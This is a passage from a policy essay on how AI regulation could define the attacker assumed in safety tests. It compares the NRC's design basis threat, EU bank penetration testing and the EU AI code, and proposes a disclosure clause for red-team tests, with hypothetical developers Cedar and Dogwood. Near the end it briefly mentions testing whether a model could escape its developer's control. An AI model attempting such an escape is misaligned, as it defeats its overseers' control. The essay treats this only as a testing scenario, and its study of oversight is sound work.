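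The process has also attracted complaints about industry influence. GAO (2006), Congress's audit office, called the NRC's process "generally logical and well-defined" and noted that trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do. But the NRC then departed from some of the staff's recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, GAO thought that these changes appeared to reflect what the industry considered feasible to defend against, and that the NRC had no criteria outsiders could review.

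Danielle Brian, who led the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told Congress that the industry could lobby NRC staff to lower the standard (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). In POGO's *GAO Report*, Brian compared two NRC-regulated sites with Energy Department sites that held the same weapons-grade material. The NRC sites prepared for about half as many attackers, armed with less lethal weapons.

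An AI regulator would face the same pressure, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to notice. But AI developers currently choose the attacker themselves. Even a regulator that gave way on some points could set a stronger attacker than a company would have chosen alone.

However, the NRC was slow to update its definition of the attacker. It ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker in April 2003, more than 19 months after September 11, and the revised rule took effect in April 2007. AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so an AI regulator would have to rely on the equivalent of the NRC's restricted documents, which can change without a new rule.

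An AI regulator would also have much less evidence than the NRC, which could count hundreds of terrorist attacks. It would find few, if any, biological attacks that a frontier model had assisted. An AI specification would need a limit on attempts, because a person at a keyboard may get thousands. The nuclear rule can do without one because a person who storms a power plant gets a single attempt.

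### Bank testing and the EU's code for AI

The European Union's rules for financial firms set a procedure for choosing the attacker. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that supervisors select must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists study who is likely to attack each firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a few employees know about the exercise.

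This procedure keeps the attacker used in tests up to date without any change to the law. A bank that criminals have targeted for fraud and a bank that a hostile state wants to disrupt can face different tests in the same year. This makes results harder to compare, because a good result at one bank may reflect a weaker attacker. Supervisors can allow for that when they read the full results, which the public does not see.

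The method would carry over best to the theft of model weights, where the attackers are hackers with known habits and the target is a company's network. It fits biological misuse less well. Investigators can trace how a criminal group broke into banks, but they have no similar record of people who used a chatbot to make a pathogen, so testers would have to rely on expert opinion to invent much of the attacker.

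The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer than the American state laws to requiring developers to specify an adversary. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must set a security goal that specifies which threat actors its protections should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. When the developer evaluates a model for dangerous abilities, it should also draw out those abilities about as well as a realistic misuser could.

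The code lets the developer decide how much money, how many hours and how many attempts to give the attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, gives little detail about thieves, though OpenAI may have told European officials more in confidence. The summary suggests that a duty to identify threat actors can produce a very short answer unless the law lists the required details.

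*Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, finds that the EU covers more models and a wider range of harms than any American state. But this wider coverage does not require developers to assume a stronger attacker. The EU includes the risk of mass manipulation, which the states leave out, but a developer could assess that risk against an amateur with one account or a government with 10,000.

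### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature could define the attackers in a statute, let an agency define them, require developers to disclose which attackers they chose, or let outside testers choose.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers fixed in statute | Every developer faces the same known minimum | Goes out of date and is hard to amend | The "advanced persistent threat" in SB 1047, which covered security but not testing |
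| Attackers set and updated by an agency | Can draw on intelligence and keep details secret | Open to lobbying, and needs expert staff | The NRC's design basis threat |
| Duty to disclose the assumed attacker | Cheap, and lets readers compare tests | Developers can still choose an easy attacker | The security goal in the EU's code, in part |
| Choice by outside testers | Takes the decision away from the developer | Results may be hard to compare, and developers may seek lenient testers | The EU's bank tests |

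Defining the attacker in the statute is the design least likely to be adopted. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. New York's legislature removed even the undefined phrase "sophisticated actors". Lawmakers might agree on an equally general phrase, but developers would then have to decide what it meant.

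An agency could do better, but no state agency, including New York's DIGIT office, clearly has the power to require developers to test against a specified attacker. State officials would also need classified intelligence to copy the NRC's process fully, though they could use public research to describe a useful minimum attacker for biology.

A new federal body could also define the attacker. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a body could hire people from AI companies and revise its definition of the attacker quickly. But it would be closer to the companies than the NRC is to power plants, so the complaints about lobbying would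 probably be worse.

Outside testers could choose attackers to suit each model, for example by adding an expert in gene synthesis after a model showed unexpected skill at it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve any private organizations that do this work and keep the authority to step in when they fail. Approval would exclude the worst testers, but a developer could still pick the most lenient approved one. If the state assigned evaluations itself, as California recently proposed to consider, developers would no longer have that choice.

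The designs can work together, and disclosure seems the best one to start with. Officials would not have to predict which attacker matters most, and disclosure would produce a record of what developers assume. After two years, an agency could compare those assumptions with real incidents to see which attackers companies had underestimated. It could then set a minimum for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and both Anthropic and OpenAI already describe attackers in some detail. Outside testers could go beyond that minimum whenever they saw reason to for a particular model.

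This order also fits the argument in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy. The report lists the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Stating the assumed attacker would be a small addition to those documents and would make their test results far more useful as evidence.

### A disclosure clause, as an illustration

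The following two sentences are an illustration and do not come from any bill.

> A large frontier developer that relies on a safeguard in assessing catastrophic risk shall state in its transparency report, for each test of that safeguard, the goal, skill, knowledge and access of the attacker the test assumed, and the time, money and number of attempts it allowed. The developer may describe the attacker in general terms where detail would endanger public safety, but shall publish every figure for time, money and attempts.

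Cedar, the hypothetical developer that tested only against novices, has a stricter rival, Dogwood. Today both could write that their testers "failed to obtain usable weapons instructions" and say nothing more. Under the clause, they might have to publish the following.

| | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Instructions for a known biological weapon | The same |
| Skill | No training in biology or jailbreaking | Doctorate in biology, with experience of jailbreaking |
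| Knowledge | Public information only | How the company's filters work |
| Access | The public product | The public product, without account bans |
| Time | 20 people for 40 hours each | 10 people for 200 hours each |
| Money | $500 | $20,000 |
| Attempts per request | 300 | 5,000 |

A reader could see that Cedar had not considered experts, and could use the number of attempts to judge how much confidence each result deserves. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a tester who fails 300 times can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 1%. After 5,000 failures, the limit falls to about 0.06%. At those limits, a similar attacker making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break Cedar's safeguards and would have about a 45% chance of breaking Dogwood's, so even the stricter test leaves considerable doubt about a persistent attacker.

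The burden on developers should be small, because a company that runs a serious test already knows these facts. The clause also has a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Bommasani and colleagues read the precedents as favoring disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. The number of hours testers worked is a fact. A duty to state which attacker the public should fear most would be easier to challenge because it would ask for an opinion.

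The clause would not show whether Cedar had chosen sensibly, and it would not require Cedar to test against anyone else. It also would not show whether Dogwood's testers were any good. A biologist might have a doctorate and some jailbreaking experience but little talent for it, and only an auditor or a repeat of the test could reveal that. The clause also does not cover what counted as "usable" instructions or who judged the answers, which readers would need to know.

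The words "on which it relies" leave another gap. A company could run ten tests, fail seven and report only the three it relied on. The legislature could require companies to report every test, but a company that had to publish its failures might run fewer tests. As a compromise, the law could require a company to report how many tests it ran but describe only those that informed its decision.

The clause also covers only safeguards against misuse. A test of whether a thief could copy the weights would need separate wording. So would a test of whether the model could escape its developer's control, because the attacker would be the model itself, which has to be described by its permissions and computing power rather than by pay and education. The public safety exception would also make the description of human attackers less precise. "A person with scientific training" might be an undergraduate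 or a professor, so in a sensitive case the figures for time, money and attempts might be the only exact information a reader received.
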